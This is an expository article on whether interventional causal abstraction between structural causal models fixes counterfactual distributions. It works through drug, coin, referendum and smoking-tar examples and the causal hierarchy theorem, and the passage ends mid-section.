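# Whether interventional causal abstraction determines counterfactual distributions

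## What do causal abstraction and counterfactual distributions mean?

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one coarser. A psychologist can explain behaviour through the firing of neurons or through beliefs and desires, and a political scientist can study an election voter by voter or bloc by bloc. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start from these two cases and ask when the coarse model is a faithful version of the detailed one. To test this, an analyst usually intervenes on the detailed model by forcing a variable to a chosen value, makes the corresponding change in the coarse model, and checks that the two predictions match. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, list several uses for such a relation, including interpreting neural networks and studying weather and brains, where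 data and hypotheses are often at different levels of detail.

Counterfactual questions are about the same case under mutually exclusive conditions. For example, would a patient who died untreated have lived with the drug? A counterfactual distribution gives the probabilities, across a population, of combinations of outcomes under these different conditions. Predictions about interventions do not in general determine these probabilities, as the causal hierarchy theorem makes precise. A coarse model might therefore pass every interventional test and still be wrong about what would have happened. The question is whether the definitions of causal abstraction rule this out.

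### Models, units and interventions

The models on both sides are structural causal models (SCMs). Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, build an SCM from four parts:

- exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- endogenous variables, whose values the model works out;
- one function for each endogenous variable, which computes it from other variables;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

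They restrict themselves to models without causal loops. Once the exogenous variables have values, every endogenous variable then has exactly one value as well.

A unit is one complete setting u of the exogenous variables (Beckers and Halpern write "context"). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the name to the fact that an SCM often describes a population, with each u standing for one member, such as a patient or a customer. A unit can also be one outcome of rolling two dice, as in a toy case from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Someone rolls the dice out of sight and records only their sum X and their difference Y. The exogenous variables are the two dice, U1 and U2, and the equations are X = U1 + U2 and Y = U1 − U2. There are 36 units, each with probability 1/36.

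An intervention replaces the equations of one or more endogenous variables with constants and leaves the other equations unchanged. Beckers and Halpern write M(u, i) for the solution of model M for unit u under intervention i, meaning the values of all the endogenous variables when the exogenous variables have the values u and i is applied. Without an intervention, the solution is M(u). Suppose the recorder of the dice decides to report the sum as 2 whatever the roll. For the unit (4, 1), the ordinary solution is X = 5, Y = 3, and the solution under the intervention is X = 2, Y = 3. The difference does not change because X does not occur in its equation. Someone who observes an honest sum of 2 knows that the difference is 0, since only a double one gives that sum. Forcing the sum to 2 leaves the probability of a zero difference at 1/6.

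All the randomness in an SCM comes from the distribution over units. Each unit has a definite outcome under every intervention, including interventions that could never be applied together. Counterfactuals in an SCM depend entirely on these definite outcomes.

### One formula for three layers

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a hierarchy of three layers, which Bareinboim and colleagues gloss as seeing, doing and imagining. Xia and Bareinboim obtain all three from a single formula. Let A and B be endogenous variables, or sets of them, let i and j be interventions, and let A_i(u) be the value of A in M(u, i). Then

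P(A_i = a, B_j = b, …) = ∫ 1{A_i(u) = a, B_j(u) = b, …} dP(u).

The expression in braces equals 1 for a unit that meets every listed condition and 0 for any other unit. The integral therefore adds up the probability of the units that meet all the conditions. The result is counterfactual because the same u appears in each condition while the interventions may differ.

Layer two, the interventional distributions, is the special case of layer three in which all the interventions are equal, so it describes the distribution of outcomes when one intervention is applied to the whole population. Layer one, ordinary observation, is the case in which all the interventions are empty. Layer three therefore contains the other two, and adds only the distributions that combine different interventions on the same unit.

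### A treatment model, worked through

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the layers with a drug and a disease. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease. Of these, 95 per cent have hypertension, and no other patients do. Physicians prescribe the drug (X = 1) with probability 0.9 to patients with hypertension and with probability 0.1 to the rest. Survival (Y = 1) depends on the drug, on resistance, and on another hidden factor, U_Y, which equals 1 for 70 per cent of patients, independently of everything else. With the drug, resistant patients survive and the others die. Without it, resistant patients survive if U_Y = 1, and the others survive if U_Y = 0.

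Every patient therefore has one of four response types. A response type lists the outcome that a unit, here a patient, would show under each intervention considered. We can calculate the share of patients with each type by multiplication.

| Resistant? | U_Y | Outcome without the drug | Outcome with the drug | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | survives | survives | 0.175 |
| Yes | 0 | dies | survives | 0.075 |
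| No | 0 | survives | dies | 0.225 |
| No | 1 | dies | dies | 0.525 |

At layer one, 74 per cent of patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. At layer two the order reverses. If everyone had to take the drug, 25 per cent would survive (0.175 + 0.075), and if nobody could, 40 per cent would (0.175 + 0.225). The drug's observed advantage arose because physicians gave it mostly to resistant patients. The four shares belong to layer three. For instance, the 0.075 in the second row is the probability that a patient would die without the drug and survive with it, which involves two interventions on the same person.

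One counterfactual question is how many of the patients who died untreated would have survived with the drug. The standard procedure for answering it has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, describes them as updating history in light of the evidence, changing its course just enough to make the supposition true, and predicting from there.

*Abduction* updates the probability of resistance using the evidence that X = 0 and Y = 0. Units that fit this evidence have a combined probability of 0.483, and resistant patients account for 0.0105 of that. The probability of resistance therefore falls from 0.25 in the whole population to 0.0105/0.483, or about 0.022.

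*Action.* Replace the physicians' rule for prescribing with the constant X = 1, and keep the updated distribution over units.

*Prediction.* Solve the altered model. With the drug exactly the resistant survive, so the answer is about 2 per cent.

Based on the table alone, one in eight (0.075 out of 0.6) of all patients who would die untreated would survive with the drug. The figure here is lower because we also know that the physician withheld the drug, and physicians rarely withheld it from resistant patients. The same calculation for untreated patients who survived gives a probability of about 0.11 that they would also have survived on the drug, so it would have killed roughly nine in ten of them. The drug would be harmful if given to everyone, but these physicians gave it mostly to people who could tolerate it.

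The counterfactual answer (2 per cent) differs from the interventional answer (25 per cent) because of abduction, the step that updates on evidence. If there is no evidence, this step changes nothing and the procedure gives an ordinary interventional probability; if there is evidence but no action, the procedure gives an observational probability, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes. No experiment could have sampled the 2 per cent directly, because it applies to patients who have already died.

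*Patterns, predictions, and actions* stresses that the three steps define what a counterfactual is in an SCM. Researchers disagree about whether they also capture what counterfactuals mean in the world. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, accepts Pearl's account for SCMs whose exogenous variables stand for real properties of the system, but rejects Pearl's further assumption that adding hidden variables can always turn a probabilistic model into such an SCM. The standard definition gives each of the two SCMs being compared a definite counterfactual distribution, which is enough to pose the question of abstraction.

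### Two models and the maps between them

Two functions connect the detailed, low-level model M_L to the coarse, high-level model M_H. The abstraction map τ takes each low-level state, meaning a setting of all the endogenous variables of M_L, to a high-level state. The intervention map ω takes each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. The allowed interventions may be only some of those that the equations permit, because an analyst may not care about the rest.

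Beckers and Halpern illustrate the set-up with a referendum in which 99 people vote and the campaign for the proposition can air one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, one for each advertisement, and one for the total number of votes in favour. Each voter has an exogenous variable that determines their vote under every combination of advertisements, and two more exogenous variables determine which advertisements run if nobody intervenes. The voters fall into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy people, soccer moms and young singles, and members of a group have the same probability of voting yes under any given combination of advertisements.

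The high-level model keeps the two advertisements but replaces the 99 votes with three group totals, and the overall count with a variable for which side won. τ adds up the votes within each group, which loses a lot of detail. The 33 votes of one group can fall in about 8.6 billion patterns, but they have only 34 possible totals. Only interventions on the advertisements are allowed, and ω leaves them unchanged.

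Beckers and Halpern stress that the example depends on excluding interventions on single voters. Suppose someone forces voter 3 to vote yes. The first group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33, depending on its other 32 members. No setting of the group total corresponds to this intervention, so it is unclear what ω should map it to.

The two maps give us two ways to predict the high-level outcomes of a low-level intervention. Suppose the campaign airs only the first advertisement.

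1. Intervene, then abstract. Set the advertisements in M_L, let all 99 voters respond, and add up the votes by group. The distribution over low-level outcomes becomes a distribution over group totals and winners. Mathematicians call the result the pushforward of the low-level distribution under τ: the distribution obtained by applying τ to a random draw.
2. Abstract, then intervene. Use ω to find the matching intervention in M_H, which here is the same setting of the advertisements, and compute the distribution over group totals and winners from the high-level equations.

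If both routes end at the same distribution for every allowed intervention, the square formed by the two models and the two maps commutes. For distributions, this agreement is the core of what the literature calls an exact transformation. Other definitions vary the details, but Zennaro (2022) reviewed the field in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* and found that all the proposals rest on some exact or approximate version of commuting with interventions. Lorenz and Tull state the idea in its most general form. Their "fundamental rule" of abstraction is that applying τ to the input and then asking the high-level question gives the same result as asking the corresponding low-level question and then applying τ to the answer. They leave open what sort of question it is, and they treat abstraction for counterfactual questions as separate from the forms built on interventions, which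 suggests that an abstraction for interventions is not automatically one for counterfactuals.

### What "determines counterfactuals" can mean

In the earlier election example, no advertisement ran and the proposition failed. Would the same electorate have passed it if the first advertisement had run? The claim that an abstraction determines the answer to such questions can mean several things.

If "determines" means that the low-level counterfactuals can be derived from the high-level model, then in general they are not determined, because τ discards information they depend on. For example, we can know that the first group would have cast five more yes votes without knowing whether voter 3 would have cast one of them. Beckers considers relating counterfactuals across levels by inverting τ. This would require adding, for each high-level value, the probabilities of the low-level values that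 could realise it, as well as a second family of probabilities for turning high-level interventions into low-level ones. He points out that Pearl had studied the second problem within a single model and concluded that precise answers there rest on ad hoc assumptions.

Or it might be a claim about which counterfactuals can be stated at the high level at all. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of a nutrition study that merges grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein into calories. A question about carbohydrate alone then has no high-level counterpart. Neither does a question about a dish with 5 grams of carbohydrate and nothing else, because τ maps both that dish and one with only 5 grams of protein to 20 calories. In the other direction, *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) supplies a low-level counterpart for every high-level counterfactual query, even where τ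 merges values with different effects.

We take the loss of detail for granted and consider only counterfactuals that the high-level model can express. The main question is whether, given the full low-level model, every high-level model that passes the interventional test must also have the right counterfactuals. They are right if two joint distributions match for any two allowed interventions i and j, such as airing no advertisement and airing the first. For the first distribution, we draw a unit u from M_L, compute M_L(u, i) and M_L(u, j), and apply τ to both outcomes. Over the whole population, this gives a joint distribution over pairs of high-level states. For the second, we draw a unit from M_H and compute its outcomes under ω(i) and ω(j). If the square commutes, each member of the pair has the same marginal distribution in both cases, and the question is whether the joint distributions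 must also match.

Anyone who has the full low-level model M_L can calculate the correct joint distribution from it, but an abstraction is meant to let people use M_H instead, so they need to know which of M_H's answers are guaranteed to be correct when it passes the test. That depends on how strict the test is. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a pointwise standard that requires the two models to agree for every setting of the exogenous variables. Models that meet this standard also agree about pairs, because they agree about both members of the pair for each unit. The commuting square for distributions is a weaker requirement because it compares whole populations, one intervention at a time.

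## Why do interventional distributions leave counterfactuals open?

Comparing whole populations one intervention at a time loses information even when there is only one level of detail. We can therefore set abstraction aside for now and ask how far a model's interventional distributions determine its counterfactual distributions.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Let X be a treatment and Y recovery. A fair coin decides who takes the treatment, and a separate fair coin U affects recovery. In the no-effect model, Y = U, so the treatment makes no difference to anyone. In the reversal model, Y = X xor U, so a patient recovers if exactly one of X and U equals 1. Let Y_0 be a patient's outcome without the treatment and Y_1 the outcome with it.

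| U | Probability | No-effect model: Y_0, Y_1 | Reversal model: Y_0, Y_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In both models, half of all patients recover if everyone takes the treatment, and half recover if nobody does. Without an intervention, each of the four combinations of X and Y has probability 1/4. Forcing Y to a value has no effect on X in either model. The two models therefore agree on every observational and interventional distribution.

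For a patient who had the treatment and recovered (X = 1, Y = 1), the two models give different probabilities that Y would have been 0 without the treatment. In the no-effect model, U must be 1, so the patient would have recovered anyway and the probability is 0. In the reversal model, U must be 0, so the patient would not have recovered without the treatment and the probability is 1. A trial of any size would show no average effect under either model, although in the reversal model the treatment cures half the population and harms the other half.

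Bareinboim and colleagues use essentially the same pair of models, adapted from Pearl. In their example, a patient took the treatment and died, and the question is whether the treatment caused the death. In the terminology of *Foundations of Structural Causal Models*, the two models are interventionally equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent.

Answers between 0 and 1 are also possible. Suppose a hidden factor, independent of both coins, makes a fraction λ of patients respond as in the reversal model and the rest as in the no-effect model. The recovery rate is still 1/2 in every experiment, and the answer for the recovered patient is λ.

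### Bounds from the four response types

The four response types of the drug example apply to any binary treatment and outcome. Let a = P(Y_0 = 1) and b = P(Y_1 = 1) be the recovery rates that experiments can measure. Let t = P(Y_0 = 1, Y_1 = 1) be the share of patients who would recover either way. The other three shares follow from a, b and t by subtraction.

| Response type | Y_0 | Y_1 | Share |
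|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 1 | 1 | t |
| Harmed | 1 | 0 | a − t |
| Helped | 0 | 1 | b − t |
| Recovers neither way | 0 | 0 | 1 − a − b + t |

Experiments supply a and b, and the shares must sum to 1. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so t stays free. The only other constraint is that no share can be negative. The first row requires t ≥ 0, the second t ≤ a, the third t ≤ b, and the fourth t ≥ a + b − 1. Together:

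max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ t ≤ min(a, b).

We cannot narrow this range using a and b alone, because we can build an SCM for any t in it. The SCM has one exogenous variable with four values, one for each response type, and their probabilities are the shares in the table. The two coin models both have a = b = 1/2, but they are at opposite ends of the range, with t = 0 in the reversal model and t = 1/2 in the no-effect model.

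The width of the range is the smallest of the four numbers a, 1 − a, b and 1 − b, so the two recovery rates determine t exactly when one of the interventions has the same outcome for everybody. If nobody recovers under one of them (a = 0 or b = 0), then t = 0. If everybody recovers without the treatment (a = 1), then t = b, and if everybody recovers with it (b = 1), then t = a. In all other cases, determining t requires something more, such as the assumption that the treatment harms nobody (monotonicity), which implies t = a.

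The range can still be informative. In the drug example, where a = 0.40 and b = 0.25, the share of patients helped minus the share harmed is b − a, or −15 percentage points, whatever t is. The drug therefore harms between 15 and 40 per cent of patients and helps at most 25 per cent. In that model, it actually harms 22.5 per cent and helps 7.5 per cent.

Records of physicians' treatment choices narrow the range further. Suppose we have only the trial results and these records, and want the probability that a patient who died untreated would have survived with the drug (about 2 per cent in the full model). If everyone took the drug, 25 per cent of patients would survive. The records show that 21.5 per cent of all patients got the drug from their physician and survived, so the other 3.5 per cent must be patients whose physician withheld it. Untreated patients who died make up 48.3 per cent of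 the population, so at most about 7 per cent of them (3.5/48.3), and possibly none, would have survived with the drug.

If the trial and the records also include hypertension, we can repeat the calculation separately for patients with and without it. Everyone with hypertension survives on the drug, so the range for that group narrows to a single value, and the overall range shrinks to between 1.5 and 3.8 per cent. The more detailed data helped because they isolated a group whose outcome on the drug is certain. Patients without hypertension may survive or die with or without the drug, so uncertainty remains for that group.

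### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns all SCMs without causal loops over a given finite set of endogenous variables, each with finitely many values. Two SCMs agree at a layer if they give the same probabilities to everything that layer can express. Layer three *collapses* to layer two relative to a model M* if every SCM that agrees with M* at layer two also agrees with it at layer three. In that case, anyone with complete experimental knowledge of M* could read the correct counterfactuals from any SCM that fits the experiments, even if its equations were wrong.

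By the theorem, the SCMs for which any layer collapses to a lower one form a set of Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. To apply it to SCMs, Bareinboim and colleagues treat all SCMs that agree at layer three as a single point and encode each point as a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1.

"Almost always" therefore means "in almost all models." If someone picks an SCM at random from any smooth probability distribution over these points, the probability that it has a collapse is 0. The phrase does not refer to the proportion of counterfactual questions that stay open in a given model, or the proportion of patients they concern.

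The case of one binary treatment X and one binary outcome Y shows why the exceptions have no volume. If X comes before Y, a model amounts to eight shares, one for each combination of the treatment a unit would naturally take and its response type. The shares sum to 1, so the possible models fill a seven-dimensional solid. Among the units that would naturally take a given treatment, moving a small share ε from "recovers either way" to "helped" and another ε from "recovers neither way" to "harmed" lowers t by ε but leaves both recovery rates, and everything else at layer two, unchanged. The opposite move raises t. At least one of these moves is possible unless some of the shares are exactly zero, and models with a zero share lie on the surface of the solid.

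*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) applies this move to a model in which half the units recover with or without treatment and the other half never recover. The move raises the share of units that need the treatment to recover from zero to ε, and no experiment can detect the change.

The general proof uses a similar exchange. Bareinboim and colleagues look for two exogenous settings that give different values to the same outcome under some intervention, and swap those values with a small probability. They illustrate this with the drug model, where some resistant patients with hypertension need the drug to survive. Most of these patients have a physician who would prescribe it only if they had hypertension, and a few have one who would prescribe it only if they did not. We can take 0.5 per cent of the whole population from each group and swap what their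 physicians would do if the patients had no hypertension. The patients from the first group would then get the drug in either case, and those from the second would never get it. The changes cancel out in every experiment, but the share of patients who would survive whether someone induced or prevented hypertension rises by 0.5 percentage points.

Models with the same interventional distributions can also disagree widely about counterfactuals. In the dice game, a roll of (6, 1) gives a sum of 7 and a difference of 5. If someone had forced the reported difference to 0, the sum would still have been 7. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a rival model in which forcing a false difference causes the sum to be redrawn, with probabilities that keep every interventional distribution the same. In that model, the sum after the same roll and intervention would be 7 with probability only 1/5.

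Interventional distributions do sometimes determine the counterfactuals. If X is a fair coin and Y = X, then Y always equals X when an experiment sets X. Any SCM that fits this result must make Y follow X in every unit, which settles all the counterfactuals. Ibeling and Icard give an example that keeps some randomness. In its two-variable form, Y is always 1 if X = 1 and depends on a fair coin if X = 0. This is the case b = 1, in which only one value of t is possible.

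More computing power would not help either, because the experimental results do not contain the missing number. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) studies a separate question, how hard it is to decide whether any SCM satisfies a given list of constraints on probabilities. If the constraints use only sums, written in a compact notation, the problem becomes harder from each layer to the next (under standard assumptions in complexity theory). If the constraints can also include products of probabilities, the problem is equally hard at all three layers, even though the counterfactual layer can still express more.

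### Questions that experiments can still answer

A collapse requires experiments to answer every counterfactual question about a model. Without a collapse, at least one question stays open, but others may have definite answers. In an example that Bareinboim and colleagues use for a different purpose, patients choose between a human doctor and an AI system. Three quarters choose the AI system, and 90 per cent of them survive, compared with 80 per cent of those who choose the human. Survival would be 88.75 per cent if everyone had to use the AI system and 93.75 per cent if everyone had to see the human.

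How the patients who chose the human would have fared with the AI system is a layer-three question, because it combines their actual choice with the opposite treatment. We can answer it by subtraction. Out of every 100 patients, 88.75 would survive if all used the AI system, and 67.5 of these would have chosen it themselves. The other 21.25 must be among the 25 who chose the human, which gives that group a survival rate of 85 per cent with the AI system. By the same reasoning, about 98 per cent of those who chose the AI system would survive with the human. Each group would do better with the option it rejected, and assigning patients that way would save 95 per cent of them. This calculation requires observations and experiments, but no knowledge of the equations.

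The theorem also does not give the size of the gap. If only 1 per cent of patients would recover without a treatment and half would recover with it, the share who would recover either way, t, can be anywhere from 0 to 1 per cent. That range may not matter for a decision about the whole population. But among the 1 per cent who would recover without the treatment, the share who would also recover with it, t/a, could be anything from 0 to 1.

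Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. It applies to someone who has data from a lower layer and no further knowledge of the SCM. Much of causal inference looks for modest assumptions, such as which variables affect which, that make a particular question answerable. For counterfactuals, the assumptions may also restrict the mechanisms, for example by requiring that a treatment harms no one or that the hidden factor behind an outcome can be recovered from it (invertibility).

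### Exceptions that no experiment can confirm

The measure-zero argument is persuasive only if a smooth distribution over models is a sensible starting point. Someone studying a logic circuit that they have good reason to think is deterministic would not start from such a distribution. Ibeling and Icard note that critics object to this dependence on a measure, and they prove a version of the theorem that does not need one.

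Their version compares complete sets of experimental results. Each point in their space is a family of interventional distributions, one for each possible intervention, that some SCM could produce. A family belongs to the collapse set if it is compatible with only one counterfactual distribution. Ibeling and Icard prove that the collapse set is *meager* in the weak topology. (A later version of the paper repairs a gap in the published proof.)

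In this topology, two families are close if they give similar probabilities to events that involve finitely many variables and interventions. A set is nowhere dense if every open region of the space contains a smaller open region that contains no points of the set, as with a line in a plane. The set of families with b = 1 is nowhere dense, because each of them has families with b slightly below 1 arbitrarily close to it, and each of those has a neighbourhood in which b stays below 1. A meager set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

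Neither notion of smallness implies the other. The real line can be split into a meager set and a set of measure zero, so each set is negligible in one sense and contains almost all of the line in the other. The topological theorem therefore adds to the original. It also covers countably infinite sets of variables, as in models of a process over time, provided that no single complete outcome has positive probability.

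Meagerness matters in practice because it is linked to statistical testing. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis experimentally verifiable if some sequence of tests on ever larger samples keeps the probability of wrongly accepting it below a fixed bound at every sample size, and accepts it with probability approaching 1 when it is true. They make the task as easy as possible by giving the learner a sample from every conceivable experiment at each step. Even so, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of the weak topology, and the collapse set contains no nonempty open set.

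The hypothesis that a treatment always works (b = 1) would settle t. One failure would refute it, but a million successes would not verify it, because they would also be likely if the true rate were 0.99999999. In general, experiments cannot verify any hypothesis that would let us infer all counterfactuals from experimental data. A researcher who relies on one has to defend it on other grounds, such as knowledge of how the mechanism works.

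The proof also shows which questions stay open. Ibeling and Icard require that, among units that would naturally go without the treatment, both outcomes have positive probability with the treatment and without it. This condition keeps the range for t open within the group. Whenever it holds and X comes first in the causal order, at least two counterfactual distributions fit the experiments. They disagree about the share of units that the treatment helps, and about the probability that the treatment would have been sufficient for recovery in a unit that went without it and did not recover. Knowing the order of the variables therefore does not settle these questions, which are standard in medicine and law.

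### Marginal, joint and individual outcomes

Statisticians usually call Y_0 and Y_1 potential outcomes. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) restates the hierarchy in these terms and sorts causal questions by the information needed to answer them.

| Information required | Examples | What remains unknown after a randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal distribution of each potential outcome | Average effect; difference between the two median outcomes | Nothing, given enough data |
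| Joint distribution of potential outcomes | Shares helped and harmed; probability that the treatment was necessary for recovery | How the outcomes go together in the same unit |
| Outcomes of an individual | Effect of the treatment on one particular patient | How the outcomes go together, and which unit has which pair |

Questions in the first row belong to layer two, and those in the other rows belong to layer three. Randomisation gives the marginal distributions because each arm of a trial is a fair sample of one potential outcome. No patient is in both arms, so the trial contains no direct evidence about pairs of potential outcomes for the same patient.

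The same problem arises for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. Suppose a blood marker has a standard normal distribution both with and without the treatment. The treatment might change nobody's marker, or it might reverse the sign of everyone's, in which case individual effects would have a variance of 4. The average effect is zero either way. The marginal distributions determine the difference between the two medians, but the median of the individual differences generally depends on the joint distribution.

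Wu and Wang's classification does not always match Pearl's. For example, the average effect of a treatment on those who actually took it, a common quantity in applied work, belongs to layer three in Pearl's notation because it involves how those people would have fared without the treatment. Wu and Wang place it at layer two because it needs only the two marginal distributions within the treated group. They note that this difference is a matter of convention and does not affect whether the quantity can be estimated. The question about patients who chose the human doctor is of the same kind, which is why subtraction could answer it.

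Wu and Wang also separate joint distributions from individual outcomes, a distinction absent from Pearl's three layers. In the earlier example, the drug helps 7.5 per cent of patients, but this figure does not show which ones. Determining individual outcomes requires stronger assumptions, such as rank preservation, which means that patients keep the same relative position under every treatment. Even in the no-effect model, replacing Y = U with Y = 1 − U leaves every joint distribution of outcomes unchanged but gives each unit the opposite outcome. Two models can therefore agree on all counterfactual distributions and disagree about every unit.

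## Does an exact transformation fix the high-level counterfactuals?

An exact transformation does not fix the high-level counterfactuals. It guarantees that two models match under each allowed intervention taken by itself, but coarse models with very different counterfactuals can all satisfy this condition. In the smoking example below, the probability that a smoker with cancer would not have developed it had they not smoked is 0.847 in the detailed model. It is 0.9 in one coarse model that matches the detailed model under every allowed intervention, and it can be anywhere from 0.706 to 1 in others that match equally well.

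### What the definition requires

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) introduced exact transformations to define when two models can both count as causal descriptions of one system. It begins with an example where they cannot. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. They found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease in some trials and reduced it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on heart disease, and no model that contains only the total can match both.

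In the notation used here, let I_L and I_H be the allowed interventions of the two models. M_H is an exact τ-transformation of M_L if there is a surjective, order-preserving map ω from I_L to I_H such that, for every i in I_L,

τ(P_L^do(i)) = P_H^do(ω(i)).

Here P_L^do(i) is the low-level distribution under i. The equation is the commuting square for distributions, and the two conditions on ω are new.

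Surjectivity means that every allowed high-level intervention has at least one low-level counterpart, so people who can carry out the low-level interventions in the world can also carry out the high-level ones.

The other condition is that if intervention j extends i, then ω(j) must extend ω(i). Intervention j extends i if it sets every variable that i sets, to the same values, and possibly sets others. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without this condition. Suppose X1 always equals 1, X2 is random, and the high-level model keeps only their sum. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting both to 0 makes it 0. We could map these to the high-level interventions "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", and every distribution would agree. But the second low-level intervention only adds a setting for X1 to the first, while the second high-level intervention changes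 the value that the first one set.

Although this condition relates the distribution under i to the distribution under j, it doesn't constrain counterfactuals, because it doesn't follow any unit from one distribution to the other. It also doesn't apply to two interventions that set the same variable to different values, since neither extends the other, and most counterfactual questions are about such pairs.

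Rubenstein and colleagues do not claim that an exact transformation fixes the high-level counterfactuals. In their closing discussion, they list counterfactual reasoning among the kinds of consistency they have not examined but that could be studied in later work. They claim that an exact transformation lets us work out the effects of interventions using the high-level model alone, and that statements such as "raising temperature increases pressure" make sense as a result.

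### Any model with the same experiments passes too

The defining equation depends on M_H only through its interventional distributions. Any other model M_H′ with the same variables, the same allowed interventions, and the same distribution under each of them therefore also satisfies the equation, with the same τ and ω. If M_H and M_H′ give different distributions for some counterfactual, at most one of them can match M_L, even though both are exact transformations of it.

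By the causal hierarchy theorem, there is almost always another high-level model that agrees with the original under every possible intervention but gives different counterfactual distributions. An exact transformation requires agreement only under the allowed interventions, so it can't rule this model out. When few interventions are allowed, even more alternative models can fit.

The same argument applies to M_L. It enters the equation only through its interventional distributions, so we can hold M_H fixed and replace M_L with a model that has the same interventional distributions but different counterfactual ones. M_H is still an exact transformation of both low-level models, but its counterfactuals cannot match those of both.

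An exact transformation can fail to fix the high-level counterfactuals even when it discards no detail. If τ and ω leave everything unchanged, the no-effect model and the reversal model from the coin example are exact transformations of each other, but they give opposite answers about whether a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the treatment.

The theorem is about typical models, and high-level models may not be typical. Many of them describe totals or averages over a large number of parts, which vary little from one unit to the next. Coarse-graining may therefore push a model towards the exceptional cases in which experiments do determine the counterfactuals. The referendum with 99 voters gives this some support. Suppose that each voter votes yes with probability 0.4 if no advertisement runs and 0.6 if the first one does, independently of the others. The proposition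 then passes about 2 per cent of the time without the advertisement and about 98 per cent of the time with it. Among electorates that reject it without the advertisement, at least 97 per cent would have passed it with the advertisement, whichever model is right. With thousands of voters, the figure would be practically 100 per cent.

However, the counterfactual is still undetermined in the rare cases. Among the 2 per cent of electorates that would pass the proposition without the advertisement, the share that would also pass it with the advertisement can be anything from 0 to 1. Aggregation makes this group small, but it doesn't help answer the counterfactual question for an electorate in the group.

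The high-level models Rubenstein and colleagues construct can also have the right counterfactuals. In one of their examples, the low-level variables form two groups, W and Z. Each Z is a weighted sum of the Ws plus noise, and the weights on each W add up to the same total across the Zs. The high-level model keeps only the two averages, and the average of Z equals a constant times the average of W plus the average noise. If the high-level noise has the joint distribution that the low-level noise implies, every counterfactual about the averages is correct.

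But the definition does not require that equation. Suppose the average noise is independent of W and follows a normal distribution centred on zero. We can then reverse the sign of the noise whenever the average of W is negative without changing any interventional distribution, so the altered model is also an exact transformation. Moving the average of W from −1 to 1 shifts the average of Z by the same amount in every unit in the original model, but by an amount that varies between units in the altered one.

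### Smoking, tar and cancer

A smaller example allows us to follow the discrepancy unit by unit. The low-level model has three binary variables: smoking (S), tar in the lungs (T) and cancer (C). Their equations are

S = U_S,
T = S · U_T,
C = U_C1 if T = 0, and C = U_C2 if T = 1.

The four exogenous variables are independent. U_S equals 1 with probability 0.2, so a fifth of people smoke. U_T equals 1 with probability 0.8, so four out of five smokers have tar. U_C1 equals 1 with probability 0.1 and determines whether a person would get cancer without tar. U_C2 equals 1 with probability 0.4 and determines whether they would get cancer with tar.

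The high-level model keeps only S and C. It has three independent exogenous variables, V_S, V_0 and V_1, which equal 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.34. Its equations are

S = V_S,
C = V_0 if S = 0, and C = V_1 if S = 1.

τ deletes T from the low-level state. We allow interventions on S, on C and on both, and ω leaves them as they are. Interventions on T are off the list for a good reason. Forcing tar into everyone's lungs would raise the cancer rate to 0.4 among smokers and non-smokers alike, and nothing we can do to S or C in the high-level model has that result.

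If nobody smokes, there is no tar, and the low-level cancer rate is 0.1. If everybody smokes, it is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34. The high-level model gives the same two rates. Without an intervention, 20 per cent of people smoke in both models, and non-smokers and smokers have these same cancer rates, because the factors behind cancer are independent of who smokes. Forcing C to a value does not change the share of smokers in either model. M_H is therefore an exact transformation of M_L. In Xia and Bareinboim's terms, it is consistent with M_L on all of layer two.

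How likely is it that a person who smokes and has cancer would not have cancer if they had not smoked?

*At the low level*, tar is absent in 200 of every 1,000 smokers, and 20 of those 200 have cancer because U_C1 = 1. Tar is present in the other 800, and 320 of those have cancer because U_C2 = 1, which makes 340 cases in total. Without smoking there would be no tar, and only people with U_C1 = 1 would have cancer. This includes all 20 of the cases without tar and a tenth of the 320 cases with tar, or 32 people, since U_C1 is independent of U_C2 and U_T. So 52 of the 340 would have had cancer anyway, and the counterfactual probability of no cancer is 288/340, or 0.847.

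*At the high level*, 1,000 smokers again include 340 with cancer, all of whom have V_1 = 1. If they had not smoked, V_0 would determine whether they had cancer. V_0 is independent of V_1, so a smoker's cancer is no evidence about V_0, and a tenth of the 340, or 34 people, would have had cancer anyway. The probability that a smoker with cancer would not have had it without smoking is therefore 306/340, or 0.9.

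The models therefore differ on 18 of every thousand smokers. Smoking causes these people's cancers in the high-level model but not in the low-level model. The full list of response types shows where the 18 come from.

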